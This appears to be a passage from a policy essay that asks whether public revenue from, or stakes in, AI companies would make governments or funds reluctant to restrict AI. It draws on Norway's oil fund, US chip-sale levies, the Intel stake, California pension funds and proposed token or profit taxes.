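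Norway has accepted some limits on production too. It has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore fields since 1991. Successive governments have kept the waters around the Lofoten islands, where cod spawn, closed to drilling, although geologists expect to find oil there. As at Bristol Bay, an established fishing industry would bear part of the harm from drilling.

Denmark, then the European Union's largest oil producer, went further in 2020. It stopped offering new licences and decided to end production by 2050. Oil supplied about 1% of Danish public revenue or less, so the decision cost the government little. The contrast with Norway fits the idea that dependence makes restriction harder, but Denmark also had far fewer oil workers and much less oil left to find.

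Sanders and Schneier are partly right. Dependence has probably made Norway slower to limit oil production, but it didn't prevent strong climate policies at home. Norway's emissions in 2024 were only about 12% below their 1990 level, while the European Union had cut its own by more than a third. Part of that gap is unrelated to oil revenue, since Norway already got almost all of its electricity from dams and had no coal plants to close. A government that depended on AI revenue might act similarly, with strict rules on how its own citizens use chatbots but no limit on the computing power companies use to train models for the world.

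### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The United States has already taken a share of AI revenue while deciding on a restriction. Since 2022 it has limited China's access to compute by restricting exports of advanced chips, which China could use to build powerful AI models and weapons. In 2025 the government relaxed these export controls and demanded part of the proceeds from the chip sales.

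| Date | Decision | Government's share | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20 and similar chips | None | Licence requirement |
| July 2025 | Assures Nvidia that licences will come | None | Licence requirement |
| August 2025 | Allows sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 | 15% | Agreement with the companies |
| December 2025 | Says it will allow the more powerful H200 | 25% | President's announcement |
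| January 2026 | Considers H200 licences case by case | 25% | Commerce Department rule and import tariff |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers | None | Commerce Department rule |

The 15% agreement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and legal experts questioned whether the deal amounted to one, as Fortune (2025) reported while the Commerce Department was still working out the details. Nvidia may never have paid the 15%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told Congress that the company had not paid the government any fee or share of revenue before the 25% arrangement, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

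The later version gets around the problem by taxing imports. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the January rule requires the chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China. When they arrive in the United States, they are subject to a 25% tariff that the president imposed on national security grounds (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Industry executives said officials had designed the tariff partly to protect the arrangement from legal challenges (Williams, Acton and colleagues, *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*, 2026).

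John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned in August 2025 against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. However, the order of events suggests that revenue did not cause the first relaxation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that officials had assured him of licences, and the 15% levy became a condition only in August, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*. The relaxation was part of a trade truce with Beijing, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) saw the levy as an add-on to raise money.

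Revenue may have mattered more in the decision on the H200. Donald Trump negotiated the government's share of the sales himself, opening at 50% and settling on 25% after Huang suggested 15%, according to Huang's testimony in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang also said that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". But Trump had other reasons to agree, since the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

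The government continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips to China, although Huang testified that Nvidia would pay 25% on those too if the government asked. An administration that mainly wanted revenue would probably have allowed the sales. The money seems to have made the government more comfortable with a relaxation that it wanted for other reasons.

The sums were too small to create fiscal dependence. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales of this family of chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25% share of that is $600 million, or about 0.05% of federal revenue for a quarter. Huang put the whole Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. If all of it were open,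 a 25% share would bring in $25 billion, about half a percent of annual federal revenue. Philip Morris's payment was about the same proportion of the states' spending in 2003.

In November 2026 the government tightened its controls again. It restricted advanced chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, and the investment bank Jefferies expected this to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This is weak evidence that a government will restrict an industry that pays it, because chips can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States, so most of the sales at risk would have brought Washington no revenue. The day after officials issued the rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Beijing had already been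 blocking most of those shipments, so the Treasury had very little income to lose.

### The stake in Intel

Washington's purchase of shares in Intel is the closest existing case to OpenAI's offer. On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of the company, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion that it already owed Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under a 2022 law to support chip making and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. According to Intel's announcement, the government has no right to information about the company and will vote with the board in most cases.

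Intel agreed to the deal partly under pressure. A Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court papers described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A shareholder is suing the board and the department over the deal. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms.

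The government then helped Intel find customers. During talks about an exemption from chip tariffs, Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Apple's chief executive to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 龙 in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel (Mion, 2026, *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, now visits Washington about once a month, and its finance chief briefs a Commerce official every quarter, even though the agreement gives the government no right to information.

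It is hard to tell how much of this support came from ownership. Washington's wish for more chips made in America could explain both the purchase and the help, and it had already led the government to promise Intel billions in grants under the previous president. Trump went from demanding Tan's resignation in early August 2025 to presenting the stake as a triumph by the end of the month. That looks like an effect of the shares, but the talks with Apple took place at about the same time as the deal. The deal itself did end the government's right to reclaim, or share profits from, an earlier $2.2 billion in grants.

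A fall in Intel's share price was later an unplanned test of how a government reacts when its holding loses value. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the stake's value at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The $37 billion paper loss was slightly larger than the $35 billion that a 10% fall would take from the Sanders fund's yearly payout. It caused no budget shortfall, because Intel pays no dividend and Washington had not promised the money to anyone. A fund that paid for cheques or hospitals would have had to replace the lost money.

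### Whether governments go easy on what they own

The Intel case involves favours to a company, and no one has proposed a safety restriction that would test whether the government would hurt its own investment. Research on pollution tests more directly whether regulators treat publicly owned bodies more leniently.

In "When Governments Regulate Governments" (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental and health rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. But the owners were often cities, while the regulators worked for a state or the federal government. Regulators may have been lenient because a fine on a city falls on its taxpayers, or because cities have political influence, and both motives differ from wanting to protect the value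 of one's own shares.

Volkswagen is a closer parallel. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes in the company and has two seats on its supervisory board. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating on diesel emissions tests, the state's premier, who sat on the board, let the company review a speech about the scandal before he gave it. Yet in 2018 the state's prosecutors, who had no role in managing the shares, fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went into the state's budget.

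The US government may soon have a stronger conflict of interest than the one over Intel. Cameron reports that Trump said publicly in December 2026 that he had thought about a government stake in Nvidia, although officials had not yet raised it with the company. At Nvidia's record valuation of about $5.7 trillion, a 10% stake would be worth $570 billion. A rule that cut the share price by a tenth would reduce the stake's value by $57 billion, more than twice what a 25% share of the whole Chinese market would bring in each year. The Commerce Department negotiated the Intel stake and also writes the export controls, so it could end up responsible for both the investment and the restriction.

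## Pension funds and wealth funds as political actors

A government that owned AI shares would probably have a fund's managers run them, as Norway does with its oil money. These managers have lawyers, staff and access to legislators, so they don't face the collective action problem that would keep most dividend recipients quiet. Their legal duties may also lead them to oppose a rule that the recipients would accept.

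### What managers owe

The two main parts of fiduciary duty are loyalty, which requires managers to act only in the beneficiaries' interest, and prudence, which requires them to invest as a careful person would. Courts usually take "interest" to mean financial interest. In *Cowan v Scargill*, an English case from 1984, trustees from the miners' union wanted the miners' pension fund to avoid industries that competed with coal. Many miners might have agreed, since their jobs depended on coal, but the judge ruled that the trustees had to put the fund's returns first.

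The same thing could happen with a safety rule. Suppose a pensioner has $100,000 in a fund, and a pause in AI development would cut its value by 1%. If the pensioner values the added safety at $3,000, they would accept the $1,000 loss. But the fund's managers have to count that loss, and they can count the safety only if it protects the fund's returns. If the pause also prevented accidents that would have cost the fund an average of 2%, the same duty would lead them to support it.

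The duty concerns how managers invest and does not oblige them to lobby. But funds do cite it when they lobby, and the best-documented recent example comes from California.

### California's pension funds and their oil shares

In January 2023, California state senator Lena Gonzalez introduced SB 252. It would have stopped the state's two largest public pension funds, CalPERS for public employees and CalSTRS for teachers, from buying shares in the 200 largest listed fossil fuel companies. The funds would have had until 2030, which legislators later extended to 2031, to sell the shares they already owned. Either board could have refused if it found in good faith that selling would breach its fiduciary duty.

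The boards of CalPERS and CalSTRS both opposed Senate Bill 252 anyway. CalPERS's *Senate Bill 252 (Gonzalez)* (2023) put the fund's affected holdings at $9.4 billion and estimated that selling them and reinvesting the money would cost $75 million to $125 million, at most about 0.03% of the whole fund. CalSTRS's *Bill Analysis* counted $5.4 billion of affected holdings in 159 companies and estimated costs of $30.5 million.

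The funds worried more about missing future returns. CalSTRS estimated that selling tobacco, firearms, coal and other shares had cost it about $9.55 billion in total, including compounding. Senator Gonzalez's office, which supported the bill, reported in *SB 252 (Gonzalez)* that selling coal shares had gained CalPERS $598 million. Both figures could be right, because the result depends on how an industry's shares perform after the fund sells them.

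Some beneficiaries wanted the funds to sell their fossil fuel holdings. The California Faculty Association, a union of university staff, sponsored SB 252, and the California State Treasurer, who sits on both funds' boards, supported it. Bloomberg's *Fossil Fuel Divestment Bill Stalls in California As Unions Split* (2023) reported that other unions disagreed. CalPERS's board voted 7–1 against the bill, according to CalPERS's *Why We're Opposing Divestment in Senate Bill 252*.

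California's fossil fuel pension divestment bill passed the state Senate 23 to 10, according to the Reason Foundation's *California fossil fuel pension divestment bill stopped for now*, but never got a vote in the Assembly. The chair of the Assembly's pensions committee blocked it in 2023. A year later the committee demanded amendments that would have allowed two more decades of investment in oil companies, and Senator Gonzalez shelved the bill, according to her office's *Majority Leader Gonzalez, Teachers, Workers & Climate Advocates Respond to Committee Amendments* (2024). A Los Angeles Times editorial compared the amendments to a wish list from the bill's opponents, including the oil industry and the pension boards. The pension funds' part in the defeat is hard to separate from the oil industry's.

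The funds opposed SB 252 to defend their control over their own investments, so their opposition doesn't prove that public funds protect the industries they own. The bill would have changed who owned oil shares without stopping anyone from drilling, and CalPERS argued that other investors would simply buy any shares it sold. CalSTRS has a standing policy of opposing laws that restrict its control over its investments. It took no position on a 2015 bill about coal shares because its board was already deciding for itself whether to sell them.

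The funds have taken a different view of rules for the companies they own:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 252: sell fossil fuel shares | The funds | CalPERS and CalSTRS opposed it |
| SB 1319: disclose more about private investments | Public pension funds | CalPERS staff recommended opposing it |
| SB 261: report financial risks from climate change | Companies | CalPERS and CalSTRS supported it |
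| SB 253: report greenhouse gas emissions | Companies | CalPERS supported it |
| H.R. 3357: a federal bill on shares with unequal votes | Companies | CalSTRS supported it |

CalPERS evidently supports disclosure rules more readily when they apply to others. In February 2026, it repeated its support for the two corporate climate reporting laws (*Proposed California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting and Climate-related Financial Risk Disclosure*, 2026). Three months later, its staff urged the board to oppose a disclosure rule for the fund's own private investments (*Senate Bill 1319 (Durazo)*, 2026).

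None of the company rules in the table would cut profits much, and the rules give investors information they want. The funds' support for these rules therefore doesn't show how the funds would react to a compute limit, which could greatly reduce an AI company's value.

### Britain and BP's dividend

Britain's reaction to the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows what can happen when a government threatens shareholders' income. That April, an explosion on a rig BP had hired killed eleven workers, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. In June, American politicians demanded that BP stop paying dividends until it had compensated the victims. Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, joined them on 10 June (Zengerle and Bull, 2010, *Pelosi urges BP to halt dividend*).

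At the time of BP's 2010 oil spill, about 18 million Britons held shares in the company, many through pension funds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As BP sinks Britons worry* (2010). Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, cited the "huge exposure of British pension funds" and called the attacks on BP a matter of national concern. DW's *UK pensions' worries as BP hammered over oil spill* (2010) reported that the new prime minister, David Cameron, came under pressure to ask President Obama to tone down his criticism. Many of BP's defenders acknowledged that the spill was serious but thought American politicians were bullying the company.

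The size of pension funds' exposure to BP depends on the measure. BP paid 12% of all dividends from British companies, according to Webb and Hill in *Obama Secures $20 Billion Clean-Up Fund from BP, Shareholders to Forfeit Dividend*. According to a later article archived by News Sniffer, BP supplied about 7% of pension funds' annual income but made up only about 1.5% of their investments. Even if BP had gone bankrupt, the average fund would have lost about 1.5% of its value. People argued about the lost dividend, which sounded much worse.

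The protests had little visible effect on American policy. Obama assured Cameron by telephone that he had no interest in undermining BP's value. Four days later, after a White House meeting, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund and cancelled its dividends for the rest of the year. The lost dividends cost British investors £5.4 billion in 2010, according to IR Impact's *BP reinstates dividend for Q4* (2011). BP resumed dividends in early 2011. American pension funds, including CalPERS, also owned BP shares, according to Prosser's *BP boss's impossible dilemma*, but that did not stop the US government either.

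The United States also paused deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months that year. The best-known resistance came from Louisiana's politicians and rig-service companies, whose jobs and contracts depended on drilling. One of the companies persuaded a judge to block the first version of the pause. British pensioners mostly argued about BP's dividend and share price.

Britons received much of BP's income, while Americans suffered the Deepwater Horizon spill. Americans with an AI dividend would be in the same position as those Britons if an American model caused an accident abroad. They might then defend OpenAI against European regulators, as Boris Johnson defended BP, even if they wanted strict rules at home.

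### Norway keeps its technology shares

Norway's wealth fund is better evidence for the critics than California's pension funds are, because a national parliament changed the rules to protect the fund's investments. The fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, had long excluded companies on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. In 2021 parliament unanimously affirmed that the fund had two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid companies that contribute to serious ethical violations. The Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* describes both aims.

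In 2025 those aims came into conflict. The fund sold its shares in the machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli authorities had used its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" (Reuters, *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*). Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the council then planned to examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government (The Irish Times, *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech*, 2025).

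On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Labour government needed conservative votes because its usual allies opposed the change. Stoltenberg told parliament that it had become difficult to tell when a company was contributing to violations. He also said that the seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Shares are about 70% of the fund, so its stakes in those seven companies were worth roughly $235 billion.

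Under the temporary rules, the Council on Ethics still sends the central bank information about companies but no longer recommends exclusions, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The council also doesn't publish its new assessments, so the public has less chance to object when the fund stays invested in a company.

On 15 October 2026, a review committee proposed letting Norway's oil fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and letting financial considerations override ethical ones (Tveitdal 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*). The committee would keep most of the climate requirements, but one sustainable finance group told Tveitdal that the override would weaken them in practice. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the central bank would get a larger role in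 following up with companies. The finance ministry planned a public consultation before parliament decided.

*Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud 2026) asks whether Norway can still maintain its ethical standards now that its welfare state depends on the fund's returns. American pressure is another possible reason for the suspension. Norway relies on the United States for defence, and Washington had just objected to a much smaller sale. But Stoltenberg brought up the fund's large technology holdings, so money was at least part of the reason.

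*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, a critique from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that a large enough company is now safe from exclusion from the fund whatever it does. Norwegian regulators may still act against such a company. In 2023, when the fund owned billions of dollars of Meta's shares, Norway's data protection authority fined Meta one million kroner a day for using personal data to target advertisements. The fine was tiny compared with the shareholding, so it does not show that Norway would accept a large loss. But like California's funds, Norway's parliament was protecting the right to own certain shares, and it did not relax any rule those companies had to follow.

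### Owners of the whole market

A theory from corporate governance predicts that some large funds will favour restrictions. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed it in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They describe a "universal owner", a fund so large and diversified that it owns a part of nearly every listed company. If one company raises its profit by harming others, the universal owner gains on one holding and loses on the rest. A simple version is

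owner's gain = a × G − m × H

where a is the fraction of the risky company that the fund owns, G is that company's extra profit, m is the fraction of all other companies that the fund owns, and H is the damage to them.

Suppose an AI developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, but hackers would use the model to do $30 billion of damage to other companies. A fund that owned 1% of every company would gain $100 million and lose $300 million, so its managers would have a fiduciary reason to want the developer to wait.

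The Sanders fund would own half of the AI companies and nothing else, because companies with other businesses would have to split them off. It would therefore not be a universal owner in this sense. In the example, it would gain $5 billion from the early release and lose nothing. OpenAI's proposed fund, which would invest across the economy, would have more reason to object.

Even a true universal owner ignores any harm that doesn't reduce company profits. If AI replaced workers, the companies that employed them might become more profitable, and the fund would gain while its beneficiaries lost their wages. Universal owners could therefore support faster automation and still oppose releases that made cyberattacks easier. They also face a collective action problem, because a fund with 1% of the market would pay the whole cost of a campaign and receive only 1% of the benefit.

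### What investors have done about climate change

Climate change is a good test of the theory, because emissions from a few industries threaten many others. CalSTRS reasons much as a universal owner would, arguing that climate risks "cannot simply be divested away". It supported the small investment firm Engine No. 1, which won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 despite the company's opposition. In January 2022 Exxon first pledged to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The pledge left out emissions from burning the fuel Exxon sells, which are most of the total. Exxon later bought a large shale company and increased its oil production.

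CalSTRS is also part of Climate Action 100+, a group of more than 700 investors that presses large polluters to cut emissions. Between the group's founding and early 2023, 119 companies made commitments. Some would probably have made them anyway, because governments and customers were also pressing them. In 2024 JPMorgan's asset management business and State Street left the group, after Republican politicians accused its members of breaking competition law and putting politics ahead of returns.

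CalPERS has continued to put pressure on companies, voting against 412 directors in 2025 over their handling of climate risks, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *CalPERS proxy voting engagement update* (2026). It supported 12 of 14 shareholder proposals for reports on cutting emissions, according to CalPERS's *Proxy Voting & Corporate Engagement Update*.

In 2018 more than 400 investors, managing about $32 trillion, also asked governments to put a price on carbon and end coal power. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, since both measures would have reduced the value of some of their holdings. But signing a statement took little effort, and coal was a much smaller part of most portfolios than AI companies are today.

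### Shareholder votes on AI

Investors have shown much less interest in restraining AI. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of votes in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals change from year to year, which explains part of the decline. Support for a report on Alphabet's AI training data hardly changed, from 12.3% in 2025 to 12.2% in 2026.

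Alphabet's and Meta's founders can defeat any proposal because they hold special shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that everyone with special shares sided with the board.

| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | All votes in favour | Estimate without special shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
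| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Most outside investors therefore rejected even these mild proposals, none of which asked Alphabet to delay a model or train a smaller one. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Alphabet had set up a risk committee in October 2025, which may also have satisfied some investors.

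Savers seem to want more oversight of AI than the funds that vote for them support. In April 2024 the British pension provider PensionBee surveyed its customers about proposals at that year's shareholder meetings. FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI* reports that 68% supported a request for reports on the risks of generative AI, which won 17% of votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. Much of that gap is due to the founders, whose special shares carry extra votes. If special shares supplied the same proportion of Alphabet's votes in 2024 as in 2026, then 18% overall was more than half of the votes cast by other shareholders. The comparison is fairer at Amazon, which has no special shares. There, 45% of the customers surveyed wanted a committee of independent directors on AI risk, but only 10% of votes supported it. The gap is large, though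 savers who answer a survey don't have to consider costs, and PensionBee's customers may not be typical.

Some public funds are becoming more active. CalPERS added AI oversight to its voting guidelines in April 2026, according to *Voting Guidelines* (2026). *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNapoli, who controls New York State's $273 billion pension fund, has asked Amazon, Meta and others for more information about layoffs they attribute to AI. He argues that investors need this information to judge whether the changes will benefit the companies in the long run. His request is consistent with his fiduciary duty, but it is much weaker than asking a company to stop.

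### The commission in the Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders told reporters that the public's shares would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission that would vote the shares has a very different legal duty from CalPERS's. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets it five goals (worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency) and doesn't require it to maximise returns.

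The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors could pursue the five goals even when doing so hurt the company financially. Shareholders could not sue them for breach of duty if, for example, they voted to hold back a profitable but dangerous model. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects to this protection and predicts that the directors would slow innovation.

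The fund would receive exactly half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. If the AI businesses that Alphabet and Meta split off kept their present share classes, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 52.9% to about 26% at Alphabet, and from 60.8% to about 30% at Meta. With half of the votes, the commission could block a motion that needs a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. However, some shareholders always stay away, and about 9% of the votes went unrepresented at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. With a similar turnout among the other owners, the commission would cast about 52% of the votes present and could usually win.

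Shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model, so the commission would have to work mainly through its directors. With half of a board's seats, they could block any decision that needed the board's approval, but they would need at least one more vote to order a halt. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a platform from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, proposes that the public appoint or elect a majority of directors, which would give them enough votes to do so.

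The transfer might also weaken an existing safeguard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, elects directors through a special class of shares. The fund would presumably receive half of that class too, and the trust could then need the commission's agreement to elect anyone.

Much would depend on the commissioners. The president would appoint all seven, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of several agencies with similar protections out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

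The bill's official summary describes a seat for an expert in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. A former executive of an AI company could qualify after two years away from the industry. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

### Whether public votes would slow AI

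Public directors could sometimes act sooner than a regulator because they would hear about a company's plans before outsiders did and could ask for a delay without waiting for Congress to pass a law. They would also have a mandate to consider public safety, which ordinary pension managers can consider only as a risk to returns. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expect the fund's managers to act like private investors, but the commission would have no legal duty to do so.

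Norway's experience gives reason to doubt that such a mandate would hold. Its fund also had an ethical aim ranked equally with its financial one, but parliament suspended the ethical exclusions four years after affirming both aims. A pause would cost an owner more than the sales Norway wanted to avoid, because a fund that sells shares gets their market price, while a fund that votes for a pause keeps shares that have lost value. The Sanders fund would also hold only shares in AI companies, and voters would expect payments from it.

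The need for cash would add to the pressure. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. To pay out $350 billion a year, a fund that owned half of the companies' shares would need them to distribute $700 billion. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025 and paid $10 billion in dividends, while spending $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects. A commission short of cash might welcome less construction and fewer expensive training runs, but it would be much less likely to welcome a deployment ban, which would cut sales.

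The directors' legal protection removes one obstacle to restraint, but the political pressure would remain. A commission could use its votes to slow a company down considerably if its members worried about AI, or to speed it up if they shared President Trump's dislike of "putting on brakes." The American Action Forum fears too much restraint, while Nathan Sanders and Schneier fear too little, and either could turn out to be right depending on who is president.

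Even a cautious commission would struggle to arrange an industry-wide pause. Because it would own half of every large AI company, it might want a pause simply to save them all money. Economists already worry that shared owners weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership of American airlines had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, although other researchers dispute the result.

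To prevent this, the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that has the effect of coordinating competitors. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same goals. But a company that wanted to keep training could cite the clause in court against a joint pause, which would clearly affect competition. The commission might therefore be able to stop one company's dangerous release but not a race among all the companies, unless Congress exempted safety decisions from the ban.

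## Ways to pay citizens without tying them to the pace of AI

The Sanders fund would own only AI companies, so it would lose value whenever investors expected less from AI. Congress could pay people a similar sum from other sources. One way to compare these designs is by how a safety restriction would affect the payment.

The table uses illustrative figures. Every design pays each person $1,000 a year before either restriction. The training pause cuts the value of AI companies by 10%, but people keep using existing models as before. The deployment ban cuts both the companies' value and their sales by 10%.

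| Source of the payment | Change in a training pause | Change under a deployment ban | Who bears the loss | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | −$100 | −$100 | Recipients and other shareholders | Protection from falls in AI shares |
| Diversified fund, one-third in AI | −$33 | −$33 | Mostly private owners of AI shares | Much of AI's growth, and votes in AI companies |
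| Tax on AI companies' profits | Could rise | −$333 | Recipients and shareholders | Money from developers that make no profit |
| Tax on tokens | None | −$100 | Recipients, users and shareholders | Most of the gain when profits grow faster than sales |
| Fixed payment from general revenue | None | None | Taxpayers | An automatic rise as AI grows |

The profit tax loses so much revenue under a ban because the example assumes that companies keep 30% of their sales as profit and cannot cut their costs. A 10% fall in sales then removes a third of their profit.

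### AI shares or a diversified fund

A diversified fund like Alaska's protects recipients because private investors bear most of the loss when AI shares fall. The US government could start with AI shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, and gradually exchange them for other shares. But selling $7 trillion of shares would take years and lower their price, and each sale would give up some of the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

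A fund that holds every company in proportion to its market value would also become less diversified as AI companies came to dominate the market. If they grew from a third of the fund to two-thirds, the same 10% fall would cost each recipient $67. Capping AI at 15% of the fund would limit the loss to $15, but recipients would then miss much of the growth they were supposed to share.

A payment with no link to AI would make recipients less likely to oppose restrictions, but it could leave them with a shrinking share of the economy if AI eventually did most of the work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the share of income going to physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, to approach 100% once AI can perform every essential task. They conclude that only policies that spread ownership of this capital,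 or the income from it, would then reduce inequality.

### Taxing profits

A profit tax could raise more money during a training pause. Suppose a developer sells $100 billion of AI services a year and spends $50 billion running them and $40 billion on training, leaving $10 billion in profit. If a pause cut training costs to $10 billion and sales to $95 billion, profit would rise to $35 billion and the tax would more than triple. The real gain would be smaller, because companies would still bear the cost of chips they had already bought. Chip makers' profits would probably fall, so a tax on the whole industry might bring in less during a pause.

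A profit tax would also have to be very large to fund a dividend the size of Sanders's. An extra 20% tax on the $132 billion that Alphabet earned in 2025 would pay each American about $77. At that rate, a $1,000 dividend would require taxing about thirteen times Alphabet's profits.

An ordinary profit tax might raise little in countries that import AI. In Wossnig's simulation, such taxes largely miss the income that foreign owners take out of the country as licence fees. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees themselves, would capture it. If Britain funded a dividend with one of these taxes, British recipients could lose money when Washington banned a popular model, even though they couldn't vote on the ban.

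### Taxing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a developer would owe 10 cents on each $1 of tokens sold. The companies that run the data centres would check the developer's token counts. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging investment, but this would leave much of the industry's revenue untaxed.

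Training a model doesn't involve selling tokens, so a training pause would barely reduce revenue from a token tax at first. A pause could have a larger effect on revenue from Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use, although Sanders and Schneier write that a token tax has "much the same effect" as hers. If training used a fifth of the electricity, revenue from the energy tax could fall by up to a fifth, unless companies used the idle chips to serve customers.

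The form of the tax matters too. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, an essay proposing a similar fee, suggested a tenth of a cent per AI-generated word, enough to pay every American a couple of hundred dollars a year. That is $1,000 per million words, far more than companies now charge for most AI text. Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes cited by Wossnig, notes that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. A fixed charge would therefore soon exceed the price of the service. Developers also write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could lower the token count without generating less text.

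A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems, and its revenue would hold up better under a compute limit. If a limit reduced the number of tokens sold by 20% and scarcity raised their price by 30%, revenue from a percentage tax would rise by 4%, while revenue from a fixed charge per token would fall by 20%.

But the first payments from a token tax would be small. A 10% surcharge would raise $1,000 for everyone only if taxable sales reached about $3.4 trillion, around 11% of American output. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a surcharge at that rate to help displaced workers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use, according to Wossnig.

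### A fixed payment

Congress could pay each citizen a fixed $1,000 a year, adjusted for inflation and funded from general revenue. A restriction on AI would not change the payment. If the restriction reduced the tax that AI companies paid, Congress would have to borrow, raise other taxes or cut spending.

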